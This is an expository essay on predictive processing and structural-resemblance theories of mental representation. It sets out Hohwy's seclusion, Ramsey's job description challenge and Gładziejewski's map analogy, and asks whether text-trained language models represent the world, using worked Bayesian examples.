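# Structural resemblance and the content of secluded generative models, in brains and in text-trained networks

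## What a secluded generative model is, and the question of what it represents

Predictive processing is a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind that says the brain perceives and acts by reducing the mismatch between the sensory signals it predicts and the signals it receives. It makes these predictions with an internal model of whatever in the world produces the signals. Some philosophers conclude that the brain has access only to the signals, not to the world itself. If they are right, it is hard to see why the internal model counts as a model of tigers and weather rather than a device for anticipating nerve activity. Language models that have learned from text alone raise much the same difficulty. One popular answer is that an internal model represents the world roughly as a map represents a town. The map's structure matches the town's, and people can find their way with it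 because of that match.

The theory begins with the problem of inferring causes from sensory signals. One cause can produce many signals. For example, a tiger in full view at noon stimulates the eye differently from the same tiger behind grass at dusk. One signal can also have many causes. Wiese and Metzinger, in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, call this an inverse problem. They point out that even if a fixed function mapped every cause to its sensory effect, there would usually be no function from effects back to causes. The brain therefore has to supplement the signal with what it already knows.

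The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, illustrates the problem with a brain that must tell a tiger from a plush toy that looks like one. Some made-up numbers show how the inference would go. Suppose that nine in ten of the striped orange shapes in this forest are tigers, so that before any further evidence the probability of a tiger is 0.9 and that of a toy is 0.1. These are the priors. Now the shape keeps perfectly still. A tiger would do that with probability 0.2 and a toy with probability 0.9 (sometimes the wind knocks it over). These are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of a tiger given the stillness:

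P(tiger | still) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.27 = 2/3

Stillness favours the toy by 4.5 to 1, but the tiger started 9 to 1 ahead, so it still leads by 2 to 1.

### How the model predicts, and how it acts

The priors and likelihoods together make up a very small generative model, an internal model of how hidden causes produce the data a system receives. It is generative because it can run forwards, from causes to signals. Given a tiger, for example, it predicts movement four times out of five. Perception runs the model backwards, from signals to causes. This can be done on paper with two causes and one signal, but with realistic numbers of causes the exact calculation is often intractable. Predictive processing is a proposal about how the brain approximates it.

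The proposed model has a hierarchy of levels. Facchin's *Are generative models structural representations?* describes how each level takes the level below as its data and sends down a prediction of that level's activity. The lower level compares the prediction with its actual activity and sends back the difference, called the prediction error. The higher level then revises its prediction, and the exchange repeats until the error across the whole hierarchy is minimized. Low levels deal with fast-changing details such as contours and colours, and high levels with slow regularities, such as Gładziejewski's example of spring following winter.

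An error matters more when the signal is reliable, so the squared error is multiplied by the signal's precision, which is the inverse of its variance. Suppose the model predicts a growl of 60 decibels and the ear registers 64. If such readings ordinarily scatter with a variance of 16, the weighted squared error is 16 × 1/16 = 1, which is little reason to revise the model. If the variance is 1, the weighted squared error is 16, which is a much stronger reason. Under the usual assumption of bell-shaped noise, this number rises with the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the signal, so a less probable signal produces a larger number. The negative log probability comes up again with language models.

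A system can reduce its prediction error in two ways. It can revise its hypothesis to fit the signal, which is perceptual inference, or act to bring the signal into line with the hypothesis, which is active inference. On Facchin's summary, an agent predicts the bodily signals that a movement would produce, then cancels the resulting error by moving. Gładziejewski extends the tiger example to active inference. Living humans don't tend to be close to large predators, so the model predicts that the person isn't close to one, and the person makes the prediction true by running away.

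### Seclusion

Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *The self-evidencing brain* that the brain can only compare the input it predicts with the input it receives. Ideally, it would compare its estimate of the world with the true state of the world and correct the difference, but it has no access to that state except through an estimate. Hohwy therefore draws an "evidentiary boundary" at the sense organs. The model and its evidence are inside the boundary, and the causes of the input, which the brain can only infer, are outside. A system in this position is called secluded.

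Hohwy explains the boundary with a footprint in the snow. You see the print and conclude that a burglar has been about. If somebody then suggests that hoaxers made it, you can't answer them with the burglar theory, because the print was your evidence for that theory. You would have to check something else, such as the lock. But a brain has nothing to check beyond the whole of its sensory input, and Hohwy accepts the sceptical consequence that nothing available to the brain could rule out an evil scientist as the source of all its signals. In his 2026 book *The self-evidencing agent*, he describes the position as "inescapable causal embedding but with profound epistemic solitude".

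A secluded model is still causally connected to the world, which produces the signals that keep correcting it. In the example, one observation lowered the probability of the tiger hypothesis from 0.9 to 2/3.

Many people who accept predictive processing reject this picture, and Wiese and Metzinger list seclusion among the theory's controversial features. In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Michael Anderson objects that Hohwy slides from the causal claim that the world affects the brain only through the nerves to the epistemic claim that we have access only to sense data. He argues that the conclusion seems persuasive because of the image of a mind trapped in a skull, but that it comes from viewing perception as the reconstruction of a hidden world, which predictive processing does not require. Andy Clark objects to the boundary itself, which he thinks is neither unique nor fixed in living agents.

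Anderson has a good point about the imagery, but it doesn't refute a narrower claim, that the error-correcting machinery only compares predicted signals with received ones. This claim is enough to raise the question of content, because two worlds that sent the same signals would produce the same errors and leave behind the same model. So the errors alone don't determine whether a variable in the model represents tigers, both tigers and convincing toy tigers, or just a certain pattern of stimulation at the eye.

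Philosophers have traditionally explained what makes an inner state represent a particular thing either by a causal link between the two or by a description that only that thing fits. Hohwy draws on both. Alex Kiefer, in *Chapter 8*, a commentary on Hohwy's earlier book *The Predictive Mind*, thinks the causal link matters less than Hohwy supposes. Kiefer notes that Hohwy returns throughout that book to the idea that the model recapitulates the causal structure of the world, which suggests that the relation that matters is a similarity of structure between the whole model and its surroundings.

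### Vehicle, content and target

Arguments about representation quickly go wrong if they confuse a representation's vehicle, content and target. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that does the representing. The content is how it represents things as being, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The target is the thing or domain that the system uses the representation to deal with.

Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, uses an adding machine to distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. Two of the machine's physical states stand for 2 and 3, and together they cause a third state that stands for 5. The physical states are the vehicles, the numbers are their content, and all the causation is between the physical states.

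If the striped shape in the forest is really a toy, the toy is the target, because it is what the brain has to deal with. The vehicle is some pattern of neural activity, and the content is roughly that a tiger is probably there. That content is wrong about the target, although a graded estimate such as "two to one for a tiger" can be more or less wrong, and philosophers disagree about how to measure that. If the content were simply whatever caused the vehicle, it would include the toy, and there would be no mistake.

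A further distinction is between the question of what makes a state a representation at all and the question of what fixes its content. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that researchers have tended to conflate the two or to skip the first, and that some theories that look like rivals are answers to different questions. In a long dispute that Egan recounts, the parties agree that the state that triggers the snap of a frog's tongue represents something, but disagree about whether it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Conversely, one can know exactly how the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without having shown that the strip represents anything.

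Gładziejewski compares generative models with maps, based on four features of how maps serve their users. The comparison mainly addresses what makes a state a representation. It also bears on the state's content, since he claims that a map represents partly by resembling the terrain. But someone could accept his account of what makes a state a representation and still want a better account of what determines its content.

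### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) works through an example in which a model continues "process of knowledge" with "acquisition", then a comma, then "justification", and so on.

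The first stage of training, pre-training, uses enormous collections of text. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "The tiger lay perfectly still" and the network gave "still" a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.5. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 and the procedure adjusts the weights more. The same loss can be calculated for the tiger model. Before the observation, it gave stillness a total probability of 0.27, so its loss is about 1.3.

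Pre-training alone produces a network that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Developers therefore fine-tune it, usually starting with more next-token prediction on good examples of instructions and responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to increase the reward its outputs receive. When the reward is based on human ratings, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second model trained to predict those rankings supplies the reward. The reward can also come from the outcome of a task if a computer can check it (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). Developers use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and the use of software tools, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

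When a trained network processes text, each layer produces one number per unit, and these numbers together are the layer's activation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so a layer of 4,000 units has a 4,000-dimensional space. A researcher would look for a structure that matches something in the world in the relations between points, such as two points lying closer together than two others. Activations change with every new token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Both are candidate vehicles of representation, as are the lasting connections and the passing activity in a brain.

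Williams calls a model text-bound when its inputs, outputs and training data are all text, leaving aside the signals from human feedback. Many current models also take in images, but the problem is sharpest for models limited to text. Training compares such a model's predictions with actual tokens, and never with the things the text describes, such as tigers. This is very close to the position Hohwy describes for the brain, and it raises the same question of whether anything inside the network represents tigers, or only the word "tiger" and the words it occurs with. Some critics think the network obviously represents only the words, and a well-known thought experiment about an octopus on a telegraph line is meant to show this.

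The likeness between brains and language models is loose in several ways, some of them important. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that the two are alike because both have a generative model and improve it by reducing prediction error, but it also describes differences. A person perceives from one place at one time, whereas training text is like overheard conversation that keeps jumping to another year and other speakers. A language model's own output becomes part of its input, and nothing marks which part it produced. The models of 2023 also mostly did not perceive the effects of their actions, a gap that training on tool use has since narrowed. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) puts more weight on this last difference. Animals learn by acting and so choose much of their own evidence, and their models have to keep a body alive.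 In pre-training, a network does not choose its text, and nothing in the text is good or bad for it.

The models themselves also differ. The one in the tiger example has hidden causes built in, with a prior for each, whereas a language model is built only as a very large function from text to next-token probabilities. It is certainly a generative model of text, but whether training also produces something inside it that plays the role of hidden causes is an empirical question, which can only be answered by examining the network's internals.

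Even if it does, the causes may be the wrong ones. Light reaches the eye from the tiger, but the sentence "the tiger lay perfectly still" reaches the training data from a writer, who may have been watching a tiger, remembering one or making one up. Williams points out that an inner structure might match the world only because it matches some other structure, such as a pattern in language, and that the match with language might explain the model's success. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore too quick to infer that, because language reflects the world, a model of language must implicitly model the world as well.

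## The job description challenge and why resemblance alone is not enough

Neuroscientists often say that a brain cell represents whatever makes it fire most, and people who study artificial networks say the same about individual units. William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that much of this talk is mistaken. He thinks anyone who calls an inner state a representation should be able to meet the job description challenge by showing that the state does a representation's job inside the system.

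*Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) critical review of the book, recounts one of Ramsey's illustrations, in which a theorist explains some biological process by positing a pump. When colleagues ask how the thing pumps, the theorist answers only that it absorbs a certain chemical. But a pump has to move material from one place to another. The theorist has described something closer to a sponge, and it is false to call it a pump. Ramsey suspects that many of the "representations" in cognitive science are mislabeled in the same way.

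The challenge mostly concerns what makes a state a representation, rather than what fixes its content. Philosophers already had several theories of content when Ramsey wrote. But Facchin (2021) points out in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that they had said little about how a state functions as a representation, beyond remarks about one thing "standing in" for another.

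Ramsey usually tackles the job description challenge with what Gładziejewski calls the compare-to-prototype strategy. He starts with something everybody agrees is a representation, such as a map, and works out what it does for its users. He then asks whether the inner state does something similar enough for the system it belongs to. Use matters more than appearance. In Ramsey's example, driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a map to a nearby lake represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the way.

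The comparison can also count against treating something as a representation. Facchin imagines an inner structure that works like a battery. Saying that it represents how much longer some process can run would add nothing to the explanation, and might lead researchers to study how the structure encodes content when they should be asking how it stores energy.

This approach relies heavily on ordinary intuitions, which scientists often leave behind. Gładziejewski answers that resembling a prototype is only one way to meet the challenge, so a scientist could still defend a quite new sort of representation on other grounds.

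### Why receptors fail

A receptor is an internal state that reliably responds to some external condition and passes on its effect. The most famous examples are the frog's bug detectors. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some of the nerve fibres running from a frog's eye to its brain fired when a small dark object moved through a particular part of the visual field. This activity leads the frog to snap its tongue at that spot.

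The standard case for calling such cells representations comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. On his later definition, as Facchin presents it, a state V indicates a condition T if V makes T more probable, or P(T | V) > P(T). If the probability of a fly being at a given spot is 0.001, but rises to 0.5 when the matching cell fires, then the firing indicates a fly. Indication alone is too common to amount to representation, since even the level of the sea indicates the position of the moon. Dretske therefore adds that the state must be part of the system because of what it indicates, whether natural selection, learning or a designer put it there. Frogs with good bug detectors presumably ate better than frogs without them, so the cells meet this condition too.

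A car's fuel gauge also indicates something, and a designer put it there for that reason, but a driver reads it. She concludes from the needle that the tank is nearly empty and decides whether to stop for fuel. In the frog, by contrast, the fly causes the cell to fire and the firing causes the snap. Ramsey compares the cell to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's position indicates whether somebody has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include a pin because its movement depends on the trigger, so it satisfies Dretske's definition. Yet the pin only passes the trigger's effect on to the cartridge, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

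The objection to saying that the frog's cell represents the fly is that this explains nothing further once you have traced the chain from fly to cell to tongue. The objection can't be that the frog has no inner reader to interpret the cell's activity, because people don't have one either.

Some philosophers disagree and hold what Artiga (2026) calls liberal views, on which detectors can be genuine representations. In their favour, a frog will also snap at a pellet, and it is natural to describe this as a mistake about what is there. But a faulty firing pin can strike the cartridge when nobody has pulled the trigger, and few people would say that the gun was mistaken. Facchin thinks that the liberal view leads to panrepresentationalism, on which anything that reliably coordinates with its surroundings represents them. A determined liberal could accept that, but then "representation" would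 no longer pick out anything special about minds, and learning that a brain or a language model had representations would be of little interest.

### Structural similarity, defined

Ramsey thinks some inner states do meet the challenge, especially those that serve as parts of a model the system uses to solve a problem. Such a model is suitable because its structure matches that of the thing it models. Gładziejewski adopts the definition of this match that O'Brien and Opie (2004) give in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*.

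A system, for this purpose, is a set of objects together with some relations among them. Call the representing system S_V = (V, R_V) and the represented one S_O = (O, R_O). Pick out some of the objects in V and some of the relations in R_V. The two systems are structurally similar if one can pair each chosen object v with its own object f(v) in O, and each chosen relation R with its own relation g(R) in R_O, so that:

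if R(v₁, …, vₙ), then g(R)(f(v₁), …, f(vₙ))

In words, whenever parts of the first system stand in some relation, the matching parts of the second system stand in the matching relation.

For example, suppose a nest, a stream and an apple tree lie along a straight path, with the stream 10 metres from the nest and the tree 20 metres beyond the stream. Suppose also that an animal's brain contains three neurons, a, b and c, with connections of different strengths between them.

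| Neurons | Connection strength | Places | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.9 | nest and stream | 10 m |
| b and c | 0.5 | stream and tree | 20 m |
| a and c | 0.2 | nest and tree | 30 m |

We can pair neuron a with the nest, b with the stream and c with the tree, and the relation "more strongly connected than" with "closer together than". Neurons a and b are more strongly connected than b and c, and the nest and stream are closer together than the stream and tree. The other two comparisons also match, so the neurons are structurally similar to the places. The match even captures which place is between the other two. Of three places on a line, the outer two are the farthest apart, so the two neurons with the weakest connection correspond to the outer places and the remaining neuron to the middle one.

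The neurons don't have to lie in a row, because the match depends on the strength of their connections, not the distance between them. The strengths also don't have to copy everything about the path. The tree is three times as far from the nest as the stream is, but the strengths don't preserve that ratio. Isomorphism, a stricter relation, pairs each object and relation on one side with exactly one on the other, leaving none out on either side. Gładziejewski prefers the looser definition because good maps and models leave things out.

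### Why similarity is too cheap

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, replying to Bertrand Russell, showed how little it takes for two things to share a structure. Russell had argued that we never perceive the outside causes of our perceptions and can know only their structure, a view similar to Hohwy's later account of seclusion.

Newman's argument depends on what logicians mean by a relation, which is just a set of ordered pairs, or of longer sequences. Any set of sequences will do, however pointless. Take the three neurons again, and for the other system take a teaspoon, the moon and Belgium. Pair them off in that order. Now define a relation by copying the neurons' comparisons across: the teaspoon and the moon have it to a greater degree than the moon and Belgium, because a and b are more strongly connected than b and c, and so on through the list. In general, one can always define

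g(R) = {(f(v₁), …, f(vₙ)) : R(v₁, …, vₙ)}

and then the condition for structural similarity holds automatically. The only requirement is that the second set has enough members. So if all we know is that some relations among the causes of our perceptions have a certain structure, we know nothing about those causes except how many of them there must at least be. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

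Counting only real physical relations, such as distance, and not relations made up from a list would rule out the teaspoon but leave far too many matches. The three neurons match any three places in the universe whose distances from one another all differ, because one of the six ways of pairing neurons with places always puts the distances in the right order. Larger structures match by accident much less often. Ten neurons have 45 connections between them, whose strengths can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁶ ways, and there are only about 3.6 million ways to pair the neurons with ten places. But O'Brien and Opie's definition requires a match for only some of the objects, so one can ignore seven of the neurons and match the other three by accident as before.

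Similarity also differs logically from representation. If one thing is isomorphic to another, the second is isomorphic to the first, but as Tonneau says, a picture can represent a rabbit without the rabbit representing the picture. And everything is isomorphic to itself, though very few things represent themselves.

### Similarity that a system exploits

The usual repair is to count only the similarities that a system uses. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea did most to develop this idea. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Shea observes that in many cases of clear isomorphism, the system doesn't rely on it. He argues that an isomorphism can help determine content only if the system uses it, so it must be usable. His 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* sets two conditions on an exploitable similarity. The system's processing must be sensitive to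 the relations among its inner states, and the corresponding relations in the world must matter to what the system is doing. Williams calls these conditions causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Shea illustrates the first condition with the colour of neurons. Suppose neurons differ slightly in hue, and someone pairs them with things in the environment so that the differences in hue match some relation among those things. The hues still wouldn't represent anything, because no process in the brain responds to differences in colour between neurons.

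Connection strength, unlike hue, could affect what the animal does. Suppose the animal at the nest is deciding where to drink or feed, and activity spreads from neuron a along its connections. The activity reaches b before c because the connection to b is stronger, and the animal goes to the place whose neuron becomes active first. Swapping the strengths of the two connections would send the animal to the tree, while tinting the neurons wouldn't change where it goes. Newman's invented relations fail for the same reason as the hues, since a relation that exists only as a list of pairs can't affect what a neuron does.

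A system can also be sensitive to each of its signals without being sensitive to the relations among them. Facchin discusses an example of Shea's about vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for different predators. Suppose the calls for taller predators are higher-pitched, so that the order of the calls by pitch matches the order of the predators by height. A vervet still responds to each call separately, and nothing it does depends on one call being higher than another.

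The second condition is that the structure being matched must affect whether the animal succeeds. Williams gives the example of a frog whose patterns of brain activity happen to have the same structure as the distances among some asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the differences between those patterns, the asteroids have no effect on whether it catches flies, so the match with them explains none of its success. In the case of the nest, the distances do matter, because a longer walk uses more of the animal's energy.

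Use also adds the direction that similarity lacks, because the neurons guide what the animal does about the nest and the tree, not the other way around.

### Whether similarity causes success

In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn the second condition into a causal claim. They claim that increasing the structural similarity between a vehicle and its target makes the system better at the task for which it uses the vehicle, and that reducing the similarity makes it worse. They rely on James Woodward's account of causation, which says roughly that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y.

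This holds only within limits. A map with too much detail takes too long to read, and a statistical model that fits every quirk of its past data predicts new data badly. The similarity needed also depends on the task. Gładziejewski notes that an architect planning a housing estate needs a far more detailed map than a tourist, whom the extra detail would only confuse.

A map's success should not be attributed to its own structure, even though nobody can change the similarity between a map and a town without changing one of them. Suppose that a town has replaced its only bridge, at the northern end, with one at the southern end. Visitors walking to a station across the river take 10 minutes with a map that shows the new bridge. With an outdated map, they go to the northern end first and have to turn back, so the walk takes 30 minutes.

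| | Town with the north bridge | Town with the south bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Old map | 10 min | 30 min |
| New map | 30 min | 10 min |

The average time is 20 minutes for each map across both versions of the town, and for each version across both maps. If you know only which map a visitor has, you can predict her route but not her time, which you can predict exactly if you know whether the map matches the town. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe this as a difference between action and success. The structure of the vehicle affects what the system does, but whether the system succeeds also depends on the world.

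This is a good argument that success depends on how the map and the town are related, but a weaker one that similarity is itself a cause. One could instead say that the map and the town jointly cause the outcome, and that "similarity" is a convenient summary of which combinations work. The choice makes little difference to an experimenter, because on either description, the more one distorts an inner structure, the worse performance should get. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose this test for the rat's inner map of a maze.

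To meet Ramsey's challenge, the account also has to separate structural representations from receptors. This is difficult because receptors can resemble their targets too. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room warms, so its possible shapes fall in the same order as the possible temperatures. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine breaking this order, so that the strip's shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. As long as each temperature still produces its own shape, and each shape still puts the furnace in the right state, the thermostat works as well as before, so it does not depend on the resemblance. By contrast, if someone shuffled the distances on a map in the same way, its users would get lost.

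Shea (2023), in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, draws a related distinction between structural representation and what he calls, following Godfrey-Smith, "organization". A neural code is organized when, for example, similar firing rates represent similar numbers of items. Shea argues that people have confused the two. The thermostat argument is more disputed, and Facchin argues that some receptors do meet every condition on structural representation.

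### The key and the lock

A key passes the causal test as well. Tonneau imagines trying a bunch of keys one by one until his door opens. The structure of the key that works matches the lock's, and he gets in because he uses that match. With two keys and two locks, one could fill in the same table as for the maps and the town. But nobody thinks a key represents its lock. Tonneau directs the example at Ramsey, who had described a car that gets round an S-shaped track by adjusting its wheels to a miniature S inside the car. Tonneau thinks the car no more uses representations than he does when he opens his door.

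Tonneau thinks both cases lack independent knowledge of the target. A thermometer can inform people about the temperature because they knew a good deal about heat and cold before they used thermometers. The car has no such knowledge of tracks. If he is right, a secluded brain can't contain representations, since it has access only to the world's effects on itself. Tonneau welcomes that conclusion and wants cognitive science to give up the notion of inner representation. But if people perceive a town only through its effects on their brains, nobody knows anything about the town independently of those effects, and by his condition even a paper map would fail to represent it. Tonneau can avoid this result only because he also rejects the view that perception works through inner stand-ins.

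Gładziejewski concludes more modestly from the key example that exploited similarity isn't sufficient for representation. He adds that the system must be able to use the structure when the target is absent, and to detect when the structure is wrong. A key does nothing until it is in a lock, whereas someone with a map can sit at home and choose the shorter of two routes through a town she has never visited.

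## The argument that generative models work like maps

Gładziejewski takes the road map as his standard example of a representation and names four features that it has for anyone who uses it. Its layout matches the layout of the roads, and a driver's success depends on that match. It guides what she does, such as where she turns. It can also work when the roads are out of reach, so that somebody in a European flat can plan a route across Tokyo. Finally, it lets her discover its mistakes, because a bad map keeps taking her to places she didn't expect. The argument of *Predictive coding and representationalism* then goes roughly as follows:

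1. An inner structure does a representation's job if it works enough like a map. That is, it shares structure with its target, guides action, can work in the target's absence and lets the system detect its errors.
2. If predictive processing is true, the brain's generative model has all four features.
3. So if predictive processing is true, the brain contains representations.

Gładziejewski argues that anyone who thinks the brain minimizes prediction error should also accept inner representations, but doesn't try to show that the brain does minimize it. The first premise applies Ramsey's strategy of comparing an inner state with an uncontroversial representation. Most of the argument is devoted to supporting the second premise.

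### What the model shares with the world

According to Gładziejewski, a generative model in the brain resembles the world in its causal and probabilistic structure, rather than in its appearance, and does so in three ways. The model's likelihoods match the tendency of each cause to produce certain signals. Its dynamics match the way causes affect one another over time. Its priors match how common each cause is.

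A slightly larger version of the tiger example can show all three. Suppose there are three possible causes in a forest clearing (a tiger, a plush toy and a deer) and two signals (a glimpse of orange stripes and the sound of hoofbeats). Imagine the causes written in a row, with the signals below them. Arrows run down from the tiger and the toy to the stripes, and from the deer to the hoofbeats. Another arrow runs sideways from the tiger to the deer, because deer bolt from tigers. A faithful model has a variable for each of these five things, and numbers such as these:

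| Resemblance | Made-up numbers |
|---|---|
| Priors | A clearing contains a tiger with probability 0.09, a toy with probability 0.01 (never both), and a deer with probability 0.5 |
| Likelihoods | A tiger gives a glimpse of stripes with probability 0.4 and a toy with probability 0.8; a bolting deer makes audible hoofbeats with probability 0.5, and a grazing deer makes none |
| Dynamics | A deer bolts within a minute with probability 0.8 if there is a tiger and 0.1 if there isn't |

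A walker glimpses stripes. The prior odds of a tiger rather than a toy are 9 to 1, but the stripes are twice as likely with a toy, so the odds fall to 4.5 to 1. Then she hears hoofbeats. Their probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 if a tiger is in the clearing and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 if a toy is. The hoofbeats are therefore 8 times as likely with a tiger, and the odds rise to 36 to 1.

Getting any of the three wrong would have changed the result. If the priors had made toys as common as tigers, the glimpse of stripes would have put the toy ahead by 2 to 1. If the likelihoods of stripes had been equal, the tiger would have stayed ahead by 9 to 1. Without the link between tigers and deer, the hoofbeats would not have changed the odds.

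Something in the brain has to correspond to the arrows drawn in this example. Gładziejewski leaves open how neurons encode likelihoods, dynamics and priors. His later chapter in *Predictive processing, implicit and explicit* describes one proposal, for a simple creature that estimates the size of a piece of food from the light reaching a receptor. The activity of one unit carries the current estimate, the strength of a connection carries the prior expectation, and two further units carry the errors. This gives an idea of what the vehicles might be, but with only one hidden cause there is hardly any structure to match. He admits that the structural reading becomes clearer in models with many linked variables. Critics reply that nobody has shown that the brain contains anything with the structure of the drawing.

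One way to fill this gap would be to show that learning guarantees a match. In a footnote, Gładziejewski reports a reviewer's suggestion that it does. On the reviewer's reasoning, minimizing prediction error amounts to finding the model that makes the sensory signals most probable, so the world's structure should necessarily shape the model's.

"Necessarily" is too strong, because a model can predict well without having the right parts. We could remove the deer from the walker's model and make hoofbeats depend directly on whether there is a tiger, with probability 0.2 if there is and 0.025 if there isn't. Over that one minute, the smaller model gives every combination of stripes and hoofbeats exactly the same probability as the full one, so it predicts the signals equally well even though it lacks one of the three causes. More kinds of signal, or a longer period of observation, would usually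 reveal the difference.

### From a good match to successful action

For a generative model to work like a map, its resemblance to the world has to guide action, but people usually describe the model's function as reducing prediction error. Gładziejewski connects the two through the neuroscientist Karl Friston's version of the theory, in which reducing error is a means of staying alive. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. Starvation and serious injury lie outside that range and are improbable states for a living creature of its kind. The brain can't calculate that improbability directly, but it can keep prediction error low, which has roughly the same effect as avoiding improbable states.

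On this view, the structural match helps the organism in three steps:

1. The better the model's likelihoods, dynamics and priors match the world, the more accurate the hypotheses that perceptual inference selects.
2. The more accurate the hypotheses, the less prediction error the resulting actions produce.
3. The less error the actions produce, the more reliably the organism stays in conditions it can survive.

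Somebody who mistakes a live tiger for a toy and tries to hug it will probably receive signals very different from the ones she predicted, though she might be lucky. Gładziejewski accepts Hohwy's point that a false hypothesis can sometimes keep prediction error low, so he limits the claim to long-run averages. Suppose tigers attack one in five people who hug them. Someone who takes every tiger for a toy has a probability of 0.8 of avoiding attack in her first encounter, but only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of avoiding attack in all of her first ten.

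Success due to luck evens out in the long run, but success due to mistakes that are useful every time does not. Running away from a toy tiger wastes a few minutes, while mistaking a real tiger for a toy can be fatal, so a creature whose priors exaggerate the number of tigers might well outlive one whose priors are correct. A defender could reply that the accurate creature would do just as well if it also considered how harmful each mistake would be. But in Friston's version of the theory, the model also includes the organism's needs as a kind of expectation. For example, the walker expects that no tiger is close, and she makes this true by running.

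That expectation is false when she sees the tiger, so its usefulness can't come from matching the facts. In another footnote, Gładziejewski compares such an expectation to a cross that marks a destination on a map rather than the traveller's current position. The distinction is sensible, but it means that only some of the model's priors should resemble the world as it is. Anyone testing the account would need to know which ones.

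### A model made for one kind of organism

Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, accepts Gładziejewski's four features and puts the organism's needs at the centre of the account. He is responding to a tradition in which perception is seen as a means of controlling action, and the brain is therefore thought to have no use for a copy of the world. Williams agrees that perception serves to control action but rejects the conclusion, because an animal may cope with its surroundings by copying parts of them.

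The copy covers only what bears on keeping the body in working order. Daniel Williams says that the generative model represents an animal's *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the animal's surroundings as they matter to it. Williams thinks this answers the philosopher John Haugeland's question of what would stop an inner scale model from growing until it reproduced the whole universe. The walker's model shows how needs could set a limit, since it can leave out the deer if the walker only wants to avoid tigers, but not if the walker is hunting deer.

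If the model's contents depend so heavily on the organism, there may be nothing independent for the model to resemble. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues say that if the brain is a scientist, it is a crooked and fraudulent one. Williams replies that scientific models are still models even though they too are selective, idealized and built for particular purposes. He adds that facts about how an organism relates to its surroundings are objective. For example, whether a gap is wide enough to escape through depends on the animal's size, but a model can still be right or wrong about it.

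I think the reply succeeds, though it makes the account harder to test. An experimenter first has to work out which relations matter to the animal, rather than simply compare its brain with a plan of its enclosure. Ideally she would do this before looking at the recordings, because with enough relations to choose from, she would be likely to find one that fits.

### Working without the target

Gładziejewski uses Ramsey's car to explain how an inner structure can work in its target's absence. The car gets round an S-shaped track with the help of a miniature S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the steering wheel.

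Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, calls the groove weakly decouplable. A representation is weakly decouplable if it can guide action while its target has no causal connection with the vehicle or with the component that uses the vehicle. The track (the target) acts on neither the groove (the vehicle) nor the steering wheel (the component that uses it), although the car as a whole is on the track.

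A representation is strongly decouplable if it can guide action while its target has no causal connection with the system. To illustrate this, Gładziejewski adds a miniature car and a miniature track to the inside of the big car. Before the big car sets out, the miniature tries several grooves, and the big car uses the one that worked best. He requires only that a representation be weakly decouplable.

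In his paper on predictive coding, Gładziejewski calls the two degrees partial and complete detachment, and compares the generative model in ordinary perception to satellite navigation. The driver's next turn depends on the map in the device, which covers bends she can't see yet. But she is still on the road, and she keeps correcting her course by what she sees through the windscreen. In the same way, he says, the model predicts how the tiger's fur will feel before anybody strokes it.

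The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of weak decouplability, because the track never alters the groove, whereas a visible tiger produces signals that alter the brain's hypothesis about it. Gładziejewski counts generative models as at least weakly decouplable because their predictions come before the signals they predict. A tiger that has gone behind a rock would be a better example, because the model can still predict where it will come out even though no signal from it arrives for a few seconds.

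Complete detachment would let people think about the distant past, the far future and things that never happen. Gładziejewski calls his case for it speculative, since predictive processing is mainly a theory of perception and action. He offers three kinds of support:

- **Imagery.** Brain areas that are active in perception and movement are also active when people imagine things or use concepts. The model might be producing sensory activity from the top down, with nothing outside to cause it.
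- **Counterfactual prediction.** Friston and others suggest that the model encodes how the signals, and their precision, would change under actions that the organism hasn't taken. It could then choose the action that should reduce its uncertainty most.
- **Dreaming.** Allan Hobson and Friston propose that during REM sleep the brain runs its model without correction from the senses and removes redundant parameters, which makes the model predict better after waking.

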